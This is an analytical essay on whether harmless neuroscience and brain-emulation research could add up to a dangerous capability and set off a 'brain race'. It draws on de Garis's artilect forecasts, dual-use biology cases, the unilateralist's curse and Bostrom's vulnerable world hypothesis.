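# Could harmless research start a "brain race"? Dual-use science and the Manhattan and Apollo comparisons

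## What is a "brain race"?

A brain race is a competition between states or companies to be the first to build machines or implants that reproduce, exceed or enhance the human mind. The machines could be computers that copy the workings of a brain or artificial intelligence built on principles taken from it, while the implants connect a living brain to a computer. Most of the underlying research has ordinary aims. Scientists map nerve cells to help treat Alzheimer's disease, and engineers design implants to help people with spinal injuries move a hand again. The worry is that this research could together produce something so powerful that governments or companies would rush to get it first.

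The usual comparisons are with two American programmes. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the Apollo programme landed people on the Moon in 1969. According to *Brain shot* in Science News, when President Obama announced a plan to study the brain in April 2013, people were quick to see it as the next Manhattan Project or moon shot.

### Three uses of the phrase

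People use "brain race" to mean different things, and some uses have nothing to do with machines. In 2010 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held an event on Ben Wildavsky's book about universities that compete across borders for students and academics. Brookings' *The Great Brain Race* (2010) takes its title from the book.

The phrase "brain race", in the sense that concerns machines, was briefly prominent in 2013. The European Commission had just announced the Human Brain Project, which set out to model the brain on a computer. On 18 February The New York Times reported that the Obama administration was preparing a Brain Activity Map, a project to study how nerve cells interact in a working brain. The technology careers site Dice presented the two plans as competitors under the headline *U.S. Joins Google, Microsoft in "Brain Race"* (2013), but conceded that the race had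 only one contestant because the American project did not yet officially exist. In June the medical journal Annals of Neurology published an item titled *First volley in the brain race?* (2013), with a subtitle that described Europe as at the starting line and the United States as trying to catch up.

Some of this language came from President Obama, who called in his State of the Union address for research on a scale "not seen since the height of the Space Race". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) repeated the line when the project, by then renamed the BRAIN Initiative, began. In Brown Political Review's *Brain Race*, the student journalist Sebastian Łucek attributed the claim that a brain race was under way to Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Human Brain Project, but did not say when or where Markram had made it. In Scientific American's *Big Neuroscience*, a columnist found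 the talk of moon shots and last frontiers tiresome, and pointed out that the billions of dollars for the American project were still only hoped for.

In 2013 "brain race" was mostly a headline, because the American and European projects had no clear shared goal. Physics Today's *The brain is big science* (2013) explained that the Americans mainly wanted new experimental tools, while the Europeans wanted models and computing.

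The idea behind it is much older. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a mailing-list post, summarised a magazine interview with the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves. It described a race to create those machines as one of the main forms of competition in the coming century. This second use, a forecast of rival projects to build artificial brains, has a finishing line and a prize. De Garis's main texts on the subject do not contain the words "brain race", but they come closest to a full account of how one might happen.

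The third use is current and concerns brain-computer interfaces, devices that link the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. The News International's *Who will lead the Brain-Computer Interface race?* (2026) describes a race between a country, China, and a company, Elon Musk's implant firm Neuralink. Bettelheim (2026), in *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry*, uses the milder word "rivalry" for the same contest.

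### Hugo de Garis's forecast

De Garis worked on the technology he warned about. In the 1990s he headed a "Brain Builder Group" at a research institute in Kyoto. By 2008 he was directing a four-year project at Xiamen University in China to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 neural-network modules. His forecast reflects both his need to raise money and promote the field and his fear of where it would end up.

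De Garis wrote the early version of the forecast in May 1989, in an essay called *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990). "Artilect" is his word for an artificial intellect. The essay compared researchers in artificial intelligence with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. He thought very few of those physicists considered what a nuclear age would be like when they first learned that the uranium atom could split. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, also from 1989, de Garis (1989) asked for a world conference on whether such machines should exist. *The Artilect War*, his 2008 conference paper, gives a longer version of the forecast with several more steps.

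It starts with better tools for neuroscience, and here he does offer an argument. He takes 100 billion nerve cells, gives each one 10,000 connections, and lets each connection signal at no more than 10 bits per second:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits per second.

The best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to that rate, he says, yet were nowhere near human intelligence. So engineers must lack knowledge of how the brain uses its circuits, rather than raw computing power, and new instruments would supply that knowledge. In the 2008 paper, these instruments are molecule-sized robots, and he doesn't explain how anyone would make them. The 1989 version is more modest, suggesting that brain-like computers would let physiologists experiment on machines as well as biological specimens.

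De Garis also expects neuroscience and the engineering of artificial brains to merge, much as theoretical and experimental physics are parts of one subject. Neuroscientists would test a theory on an artificial brain and use the result to improve the theory, which engineers would then use to build the next artificial brain. Such a loop is a reason to expect progress to speed up. The argument is weaker if engineers can reach high intelligence by a route that owes little to biology. The loop may still operate, but brain science would no longer determine when they succeed.

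The third link is useful products, above all household robots. More intelligent machines would be more useful in the home, so people would buy them. He gives this a little more support in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, where he says that over roughly thirty years brain-based computers could clean the house, teach the children and help experts make decisions. He thought they would be too useful to suppress, so he saw no case for stopping the work at that point, including his own. This is a plausible reason why nobody would object early on, but it is little help in estimating how many robots people would buy, or at what price.

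In the 2008 paper, the artificial-brain industry then becomes the largest in the world, and rival national institutions for brain building appear, "equivalent to NASA and ESA for space travel", the American and European space agencies. De Garis introduces these steps in two sentences, and when he returns to the industry later, he doesn't estimate its size or compare it with other industries. He also doesn't explain why governments would set up agencies for something he expects private customers to be eager to buy. NASA and ESA are an odd example of rivals, since they have flown many missions together and America's opponent in the space race was the Soviet Union. Both steps are assertions, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on them, because the 1989 essay goes straight from brain-like machines to the military, without the household robots, the industry or the agencies.

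The last step before disaster in de Garis's argument is momentum, both economic and military. He again asserts, without giving reasons, that the world's largest industry would be very hard to stop. He does give reasons for the military momentum. In 1989 he wrote that a world state able to enforce a ban on artilects was unlikely to exist within 20 to 50 years. Without one, each military power would say it was too dangerous to stop, in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots". By 2008 he had named the two sides as China and the United States, and he listed the point among the arguments that supporters of artilects would make.

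De Garis had described the trigger more exactly some years before, in a text that Eugene Leitl forwarded to a mailing list in 1997. He wrote that he could see the United States spending heavily on brain building only if the field seemed to matter for national security. In that case, he thought, the Americans could not let the Chinese get too far ahead. He added that his own group was by then working closely with Chinese colleagues. This reasoning is better than the flat predictions around it because it is conditional, with intense rivalry starting only once a government sees strategic value in the field.

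The rest of his account is speculation. Humanity splits into "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who would kill to prevent it, and late in the twenty-first century their war leaves billions dead. He bases the death toll on a curve through three earlier wars, the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). Three points chosen for their size cannot support a forecast a century ahead. His dates are no more reliable. In 1989 he predicted artilects between 2009 and 2039, and the 2008 paper predicts that devices will store one bit on each atom by about 2020, enough to hold a trillion trillion bits in a person's hand, but nobody sells such a device. His predictions also became more certain over the years without new evidence to justify it. In 1989 he wrote that military pressure "may" keep the research going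 until it is too late, while in 2008 he wrote that nearly everything "will" happen.

### Shared research, races and ordinary competition

Without the robots and the war, de Garis's chain has two halves. Knowledge accumulates from many sources, and then rivals fight over what it makes possible. Describing each half requires two terms.

*Dual-use research* is research done for a benign purpose whose results can also do serious harm. A locksmith who studies why a popular lock fails, in order to design a better one, also learns how to break into houses that still have the old one. Export control officials use "dual-use" more loosely, for anything with both civilian and military applications. Brain implants fit this looser sense. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026), which advises the US Congress, expects the same class of device to treat neurological patients,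 enhance soldiers and provide brain data for training artificial intelligence. Whether implants also fit the stricter sense depends on how much harm those later uses could do. Medical and non-medical work is also hard to separate. When Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied Chinese brain interfaces meant for purposes other than therapy, its analysts had to include medical ones because these underpin much of the country's research.

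A *research stream* is many separate projects, with different aims and funders, whose results build on one another. The weather forecast on a phone comes out of one. Mathematicians studied how fluids flow, space agencies launched satellites, and chip designers made computers faster. Most of them weren't trying to improve weather forecasts, and nobody was in charge of the whole effort. Brain research works the same way. For example, Kosal and Putney (2023), in *Neurotechnology and international security*, count brain-computer interfaces among the technologies that publicly funded brain projects made possible, and they expect the military as well as hospitals to take an interest.

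A *technology race* is a competition in which actors hurry because they expect a large advantage from being first. For example, if two drug companies are close to developing the same molecule, the first to file gets the patent, and the other may have spent years on a medicine it cannot sell. An *arms race* is a competition in which rivals build up weapons in response to each other. The closest everyday example is probably people buying large cars. One driver buys a heavy vehicle to feel safe in a collision, the neighbours feel less safe and buy heavier ones, and in the end they have all paid more without being better protected than before.

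The difference matters because a technology race ends when somebody gets the patent, while an arms race can continue for as long as each side responds to its rival's bigger cars or missiles with bigger ones of its own. De Garis moves from one kind of race to the other. His national brain-building agencies are in a technology race, and his defence ministries, each watching the other's soldier robots, are in an arms race. A brain race as defined above is a technology race, since the aim is to be first, but it could become an arms race if the winner's machines became weapons and the loser built its own in response.

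Both kinds differ from ordinary scientific competition. Two laboratories looking for the same gene both want to publish first, and the one that comes second loses some glory and perhaps a grant, but its members can still read the winning paper and build on it. In a race, coming second looks dangerous or ruinous, and that fear makes people hurry, accept more risk and share less. A laboratory might bring its timetable forward, drop a safety test and stop publishing because of what it believes a rival is about to achieve. Any one of these can happen without a race. Companies keep secrets to protect their patents, and plenty of scientists cut corners with no rival in sight. A race combines all three with the fear of coming second. The fear need not be well founded, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is close will behave much like one that is right.

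By that standard, the events of 2013 look even less like a race. Akst reports in *Doubling Up on Brain Power* that within about a year of the headlines, the American and European projects had agreed to a structured partnership, which teams afraid of coming second do not usually do.

The idea of a brain race therefore contains two claims, which de Garis does not separate. The first is that individually harmless projects can add up to a dangerous capability. The second is that getting close to such a capability can start a race, because the prize seems attainable and nobody wants a rival to take it. Either could be true without the other. Laboratories might produce something dangerous while still sharing all their findings and without hurrying, and states might race towards a prize that proves harmless or unreachable. The two claims also need different evidence, because the first depends on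 how scientific results combine and the second on what governments and companies do once they think they are close.

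## How can harmless projects add up to a dangerous capability?

A dangerous capability usually needs several components. For example, the small drones that soldiers use to drop grenades need a light battery, a small camera, a motion sensor, a radio link and software that keeps the aircraft level. The groups that supplied these parts had different aims, as groups in any research stream do. Phone makers wanted better batteries, cameras and sensors, while hobbyists wrote flight software because they liked flying model aircraft. These groups didn't need to know about one another for a weapon to become possible.

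Once results are public, other people can combine them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how staff at an American magazine, the Progressive, pieced together how the hydrogen bomb worked. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew this, and all four kept it secret. The article's writer had worked from public sources, but the US government still won a temporary injunction against the article in 1979. The magazine later published it.

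Readers of the Progressive still couldn't build a hydrogen bomb, because publication doesn't supply the money, equipment and unwritten practical skill that are also needed. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state could make nuclear weapons, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

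The last part of the mechanism is that reviewers look at one project at a time. The American policy on dual-use biology that Lewis and colleagues describe covered a study only if it involved both a listed kind of experiment and a listed organism, so it was easy to imagine hazardous work that fell outside it. The safety statement in *Highly Pathogenic H5 Influenza Viruses Isolated between 2016 and 2017*, a paper on bird flu, describes a typical review. A University of Wisconsin–Madison committee read the manuscript and concluded that its studies did not meet the policy's criteria. The committee may well have been right, but the policy did not require it to consider what the paper would make possible when combined with other research. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, judge that the "dual use" label has failed even at its more modest job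 of identifying which research needs extra scrutiny.

Lewis and colleagues compare hazardous information to the pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous while many others are still missing, and the pieces that are hardest to find are the most hazardous. A published paper can therefore become more dangerous as other research fills in the missing pieces. A committee might be right to approve a paper, but five years later other people's results might have supplied everything else needed for a dangerous capability.

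### The numbers in a simple model

The numbers that follow are an illustration, and they don't describe any real technology. Suppose a capability needs five components. Three independent groups work on each one, and every group has a 50% chance of success. All three groups fail on a given component with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. The chance that somebody solves all five is

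0.875⁵ ≈ 0.51.

If one group gives up, two groups remain on its component, and the chance of solving that component falls to 75%. The overall chance becomes 0.75 × 0.875⁴, or about 44%, a drop of 7 percentage points. With six groups on each component, the overall chance is about 92%, and losing one group lowers it by only 1.5 percentage points.

| Groups per component | Chance that all five are solved | Chance after one group leaves | Difference in points |
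|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0% | 3 |
| 2 | 24% | 16% | 8 |
| 3 | 51% | 44% | 7 |
| 6 | 92% | 91% | 1.5 |

If only one group works on each component, the capability depends on every group succeeding and will probably never exist. When many groups work on each component, the capability is nearly certain to be developed and each project barely affects the outcome, because other groups can make up for one that fails or leaves.

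The assumption of independence matters because groups working on the same component often fail for the same reason, such as a missing instrument or a law of nature. In the extreme case, each component has a 50% chance of being solvable, and every group working on it succeeds if it is. A single group's chance of success is still 50%, but the chance of solving all five components is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, whether three groups work on each component or sixty.

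Links between components can have the opposite effect. A better microscope might help with all five, so that success on one makes success on the others more likely. Groups also copy methods that work, abandon problems that others have solved and apply for the grants of groups that leave. If a new group takes over the grant, a departure may make no difference. The model also leaves out the work of putting the five components together. If that had a 20% chance of success, the 92% would fall to 18%.

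### "Someone else would do it anyway"

A scientist in the crowded version of the model could say that somebody else would do her work anyway, and she would be nearly right. People have used this defence for much worse things than research. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, arguing in 2002 that if Britain stopped supplying arms, another country would.

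The argument that somebody else would do the work anyway can be correct for one person. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week in a charity job that many other people want. If she turned it down, a slightly less efficient replacement might save nine, so by taking the job she saves one extra life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie refused a job at a petrochemical company, somebody else would take it and the company would probably emit as much carbon dioxide as before. The defence works only if a replacement is available and about as good. This is often true for a junior post in a large laboratory, but much less often for someone with an idea that nobody else has had.

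Even then the subtraction is incomplete, because the replacement leaves a gap elsewhere that another person fills, and so on along a chain (Todd, 2012, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*). A small difference in probability can also matter a great deal when the stakes are large. If the capability in the model would kill a million people, a difference of 1.5 percentage points amounts to 15,000 expected deaths. The philosopher Jonathan Glover called overlooking this a "size illusion", according to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College course notes on his 1975 paper about the "anyway" defence. His example was a donation that barely reduces a famine but may still save someone's life.

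The defence fails as a rule for everyone. In the model, thirty groups work on the five components, and each correctly puts its own contribution at about 1.5 points. Those contributions total 44 points, but if all thirty groups stopped, the chance would fall from 92% to zero. No group counts the other 48 points, because each assumes that the others would replace it. The six groups working on any one component could also bring the chance to zero by stopping together, even though each group's own work makes little difference.

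Glover made a similar point with a story about a hundred bandits who come to a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from each plate. No villager would notice losing one bean, yet they all go without lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a whole lunch. The story doesn't fit research perfectly, because a capability either works or doesn't, whereas every bean taken makes a lunch smaller. In that respect research is more like an election, where Glover accepted that votes beyond those needed to win make no difference.

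Glover also wasn't persuaded by the usual reply, "what if everyone did it?", because "it" is ambiguous. Everyone doing brain research is different from everyone doing brain research for an army. A better reply is to ask who is deciding. One scientist chooses only whether to take part, so she is right to estimate the effect of her own departure. A government that funds all thirty groups chooses whether the whole effort continues, so it can't excuse each grant by pointing to the other twenty-nine.

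### The mousepox study

In 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally made mousepox, a virus that does not affect people, far more lethal to mice. They had modified the virus to develop a vaccine that would make mice infertile, because mice periodically overrun Australian farmland. The modified virus killed even mice that had been vaccinated against mousepox. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed more people in the twentieth century than all the century's wars combined before vaccination eradicated it. The study raised fears that somebody could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine too. According to *Dual-use decision making*, policymakers became aware of the dual-use problem in biology through this study.

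Parry (2002), in *Bioresearchers*, reports that the scientists consulted widely with colleagues, the Australian government and the military before publishing. Democracy Now! reported in January 2001 that they had decided to end the project.

Lewis and colleagues describe the dispute that followed. The Australian government defended publication largely with a version of the "anyway" argument. Another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be, so it was safer to warn them. Critics replied that information about how to manipulate smallpox could only endanger people. Another research group at the same institution thought the result had been predictable and nobody should have attempted the work. Some experts, however, thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox and prompted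 work on drugs.

The government's argument is strong if the most likely danger is an accident, because a careful laboratory benefits from the warning. It is much weaker if the danger is someone who wants to cause harm and hadn't thought of the idea. If the critics who called the result predictable were right, publication gave away less, because a capable attacker could have worked out the result from earlier research. It would also mean that the pieces were already public and no reviewer had put them together.

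The case illustrates only part of the mechanism. The research had a harmless aim, and the danger came from a possible combination with something else. But the alarm came from one surprising paper, whereas a research stream reaches a dangerous capability through many unremarkable ones. The other pieces, above all smallpox itself, also remained hard to obtain, and in 2018 Lewis and colleagues still described vaccine-resistant smallpox as a worst case rather than something that had happened.

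### When one group can decide for everyone

The mousepox scientists asked other people before they published, but a more confident group could have published without asking anyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when any one of several people, acting alone, can do something that affects everybody. Even if they all mean well, the person who acts will tend to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits.

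Suppose that publishing a result would do more harm than good, and that each group has a chance *p* of wrongly judging the opposite. With *N* independent groups, the chance that at least one publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

In the main example that Bostrom and colleagues use, the true value of the act is −1, and each estimate of it contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The chance *p* that one group acting alone would publish is then about 16%. With four groups, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. If five groups took a majority vote, they would wrongly publish about 3% of the time, compared with 58% if each decided for itself.

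The 97% figure assumes that the twenty groups make mistakes independently, but scientists who trained together and read the same journals make some of the same mistakes. If all twenty groups shared exactly the same error, the chance would stay at 16%, so the true figure for a close-knit field probably lies between the two. The model also leaves out scientists' personal reasons to publish. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that scientists withhold.

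Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most others with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. They add that the curse could be real even if defiance has helped on balance, since past scholars may have been far too deferential. Both answers are fair, but they make it harder to tell from history how much damage the curse does.

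The unilateralist's curse has little effect for most of a research stream's life, because nobody sees a reason to withhold a better battery or a new kind of microscope. It starts to matter when people recognise a result as the last piece needed for a dangerous capability. By then the other pieces are public, and only one group has to publish the result.

### Why the danger becomes clear late

David Collingridge described this problem of timing, known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. As *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) explains, he argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its life, when changing course is easy. Once the effects are plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*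 describes how, in between, people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and some acquire an interest in keeping it.

In the five-component model, a regulator at the beginning sees thirty harmless projects and has no grounds to stop any of them. By the time four components exist, the danger is easier to see, but each component has customers. Preventing grenade-dropping drones by restricting their parts would now mean restricting the batteries and cameras in billions of phones. De Garis expected household robots to protect artificial-brain research in the same way.

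The dilemma tends to hold, but people can sometimes see a danger early. The critics who called the mousepox result predictable believed they could have foreseen it. Lewis and colleagues recommend trying to anticipate hazards before the work begins, but admit that in many cases nobody could have done so.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks luck has kept us from drawing a black ball so far, and we cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it.

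Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and the world can't reliably solve problems that require states to cooperate. People also have such varied motives that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

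The basic urn is a poor model of a research stream, because each ball comes out whole and its colour is a complete surprise. Later in the paper, Bostrom adds elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others along (elsewhere he calls a close link of this kind *technology coupling*). He also adds a crowd of prospectors who reach in for gold, glory and citations. This version is much closer to the five-component model.

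Bostrom also describes a vulnerability in which many people each do something slightly damaging and the combined damage devastates civilisation. His example is a much worse form of global warming. A research stream is similar in that no single contribution matters much. But every tonne of carbon dioxide does a little damage, while a paper on batteries may do none until somebody combines it with other results.

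The urn also suggests another answer to "someone else would do it anyway". Bostrom argues that even if inventions are bound to happen eventually, their timing and order still matter. A dangerous invention does less harm if a defence against it already exists, so a scientist whose work brings the danger forward by two years has made a difference.

### How often does this happen?

The main objection is that most research streams never produce a catastrophe. Research on weather forecasting, for example, has produced better forecasts. Anyone who works backwards from a weapon will always find harmless papers that led to it, but nobody looks for sets of papers that could have combined into a weapon and never did. Bostrom himself says that the overall effect of invention has so far been overwhelmingly positive. *Vulnerable world hypothesis* summarises the economist Robin Hanson (2018) as sceptical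 that technology is making the world more vulnerable to mass destruction by small groups.

Some alarms are also false. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse. When other laboratories received the bacteria that make the toxin, they found that existing antitoxins did neutralise it and that its sequence was less different from known types than claimed. Lewis and colleagues note that the secrecy had limited how many groups could work on a treatment.

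The objection is right about how often the danger arises. The five-component model cannot show this frequency, because it assumes that a dangerous combination exists and shows only how likely a crowded field is to complete it. Three or four famous cases cannot show it either, because people remember them for being alarming.

However, the good record so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a historian listed 100 major research streams and found that none had devastated civilisation. If each had carried a 1% risk of doing so, there would still have been about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none did. The record rules out a high risk for each stream, but even a low risk is worrying when the harm would be very large and new streams keep starting.

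How much evidence to ask for depends on the proposed response to the danger. Having a committee compare related projects once a year takes little effort, so a plausible story is enough to justify it. Bostrom thinks that a general capacity to deal with the worst inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* rejects that remedy even while assuming that such inventions exist. Anyone who wants to restrict a whole field such as brain research would have to do much more than show that harmless projects can combine into a dangerous capability. They would have to name the components that are still missing and show what harm the finished capability could do.

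## Could brain research lead to dangerous machine intelligence?

The dangerous capability in brain research would be building a machine that thinks at least as well as a person. A laboratory could try to do this by copying a brain or by using some of its methods.

*Whole brain emulation*, the copying route, uses a computer program that copies a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the right behaviour, by any means. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none, because it would work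 the way the brain does.

A *partial brain emulation* reproduces some of what makes a brain intelligent, but not a whole person. It doesn't have to talk or resemble a mind. An accurate model of how one nerve cell changes over several months could qualify as one, if those changes are part of how people learn. *Neuromorphic AI* is artificial intelligence that uses principles taken from the brain without copying any particular brain.

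A partial emulation of the brain could be enough to build neuromorphic AI, much as a rival restaurant could learn how a chef makes one sauce and sell a different dish made with it. The rival would need to know every ingredient and step only to copy the chef's original dish exactly.

All of these routes could draw on *connectomics*, the mapping of the connections between nerve cells. A complete map of one animal's connections is called a connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues mention scientists who are interested in emulation because they want to know how memories and decisions arise, and doctors who would like to try treatments on a model before giving them to patients. Others hope that AI with a brain-like design would be easier to align, which means getting it to pursue what people want.

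A finished emulation would be much more than a medical tool. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a wiki entry on the subject, says it might run faster than a living brain, copy itself, and keep backups while experimenting with changes to its own design.

### How far emulation has come

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record the activity of its cells, map how they connect, and write a program that behaves the same way. They record the activity in a living animal. To map the connections, they usually cut a dead brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each cell from slice to slice.

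Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and found large differences between animals.

| Animal | Activity recorded at once | Wiring mapped | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About half of its 300 nerve cells | About ten maps | Crawling and simple sensing |
| Larval zebrafish | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain photographed, tracing unfinished | Some eye and swimming responses |
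| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands of cells | Complete adult brains | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 1 million cells, or 1% of the brain | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | Very small areas, in patients | 1 mm³, less than a millionth of the brain | Huge networks of simplified cells |

The human entry for models is a network with as many nerve cells as a human brain, but not the same wiring. In 2024 researchers ran its 86 billion simplified nerve cells on 14,000 graphics processors, and each simulated second took about two minutes. They could not copy the wiring because nobody has mapped it for a whole human brain. In the cubic millimetre of human tissue that scientists have mapped, they had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

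Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each cell in the original worm map cost $16,500 in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 a cell, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian cells are larger and harder to trace. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis posted under a username, puts the cost of scanning alone much lower, at perhaps $4 billion. The estimate is for a newer method that swells the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see the connections. The scan would occupy about 16,000 microscopes for a year and require faster optics than anyone has yet combined with the method. Software would also have to correct its own tracing errors. Experts spent over 3.5 hours per cell on corrections in the human sample, and at that rate a whole brain would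 take 300 billion hours.

The worm is the best reason not to expect too much from wiring maps alone. Scientists published its wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated its 300 nerve cells. In one experiment that helps explain why, researchers stimulated cells in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often flowed differently than expected from the wiring, because cells also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections. The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, moves in a realistic zigzag, but djbinder notes that its connections have fixed strengths, so it can't learn, and that it doesn't copy any particular worm.

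Learning is also the largest gap in human brain emulation. Scientists understand fairly well how a nerve cell responds to a signal over a few milliseconds. They know much less about how its connections change over hours and days, because imaging methods detailed enough to show those connections destroy the tissue, so nobody can examine the same brain again later. Most emulation work therefore leaves out these slow changes. According to djbinder, a human emulation with frozen connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a new memory.

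Recording a whole human brain cell by cell may never be possible, because no known method can reach that many living cells without harming them. But researchers can take as long as they need to map a dead brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning in small animals how a cell's structure predicts its behaviour, then applying that rule to maps of larger brains. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

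Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the survey, gave a forecast in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay Asimov Press released alongside it. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million cells, he expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. This range is too wide to conclude much more than that a human emulation is not close.

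### The case that partial success does harm

Some opponents of emulation research object to what researchers would produce on the way to a finished emulation. They think the finished emulation itself would probably be good for the world, because a faithful copy of a decent person would start with human values. It could also think quickly, improve itself and perhaps help humanity avoid a disaster with other kinds of AI.

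They start from the premise that science usually advances in increments. A team developing a scanner will probably get expensive, noisy results from small areas first, then cheaper and cleaner results from larger ones. It could in principle get nothing for years and then everything at once, but this is much less likely. The progress from worm to fly to mouse fits the incremental pattern.

They add that some parts of the brain are far harder to capture than others. Cells near the surface are easier to record than deep ones, common cell types are easier to study than rare ones, and fast electrical signals are easier to model than slow chemical changes. This premise is also well supported, since current models fail to bridge the gap between milliseconds and days.

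If both premises are right, partial emulations will come first, because researchers will capture the easier brain functions years before the harder ones. But these early emulations may not be powerful. One that behaves like a person for thirty seconds and learns nothing would be about as useful as an ordinary language model, as the opponents accept. Their argument works only if someone captures an important part of how the brain learns before anyone can emulate a whole person.

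That order is plausible because making a program useful is easier than making it human. Small chemical changes can alter a personality. Djbinder cites antidepressants, which affect how people process emotion, and sedatives that impair memory. An emulation whose learning rules were slightly wrong might be like a copy of someone permanently drunk. It would have failed as an emulation, but it could still contain a learning method new to AI developers.

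The last premise is that AI developers would use such a method. They have the computers, the money and long experience turning promising ideas into products. Someone could, for example, enlarge an emulated mouse's cortex many times over and train the result on tasks that no mouse performs, though nobody knows whether it would be very intelligent. The opponents also concede that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, which they attribute to how little neuroscientists have worked out. That could be right, but the record would look the same if studying the brain could teach engineers nothing they couldn't find for themselves.

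Together, the premises lead to the claim that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be harmful, while solving nearly all of it would help. The percentages are not measurements, and there is no agreed scale for them. They express the idea that harm would begin early in the research, well before any benefit.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a finished emulation would do ten times as much good as the partial stage does harm, and that every project that makes real progress does this harm, whether or not it eventually succeeds. A project would then need more than a 10% chance of finishing to be worthwhile. If finishing were only twice as good as the partial stage is bad, it would need more than a 50% chance. A careful funder might accept the first bet, but few people would give any current project a 50% chance of emulating a human.

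The opponents worry less about ordinary neuroscience than about a determined programme that draws on it to emulate a whole human brain. They think ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce a dangerous partial emulation soon, because emulation is so difficult that nobody will get close without trying. A programme that aims at a whole brain, in their view, has to solve the dangerous parts to reach its goal.

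### Secrecy and shortcuts

A secret project could avoid the problem by publishing nothing until it had a complete emulation, but the opponents doubt that anyone could run one. The work would take many years and a large staff, and people change jobs. Even if no files were stolen, outsiders who learned that a method worked would know it was worth looking for. A team that could copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, so a leak at any point could give AI developers what they wanted.

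A project could try to copy the brain without understanding it, by scanning all of it and simulating the result. In principle, this would reveal no general method for building machine intelligence. In practice, the team would have to test its program on small pieces of brain, model single cells and look for simplifications that make the calculation feasible. Each of these steps produces a partial emulation or the tools to make one.

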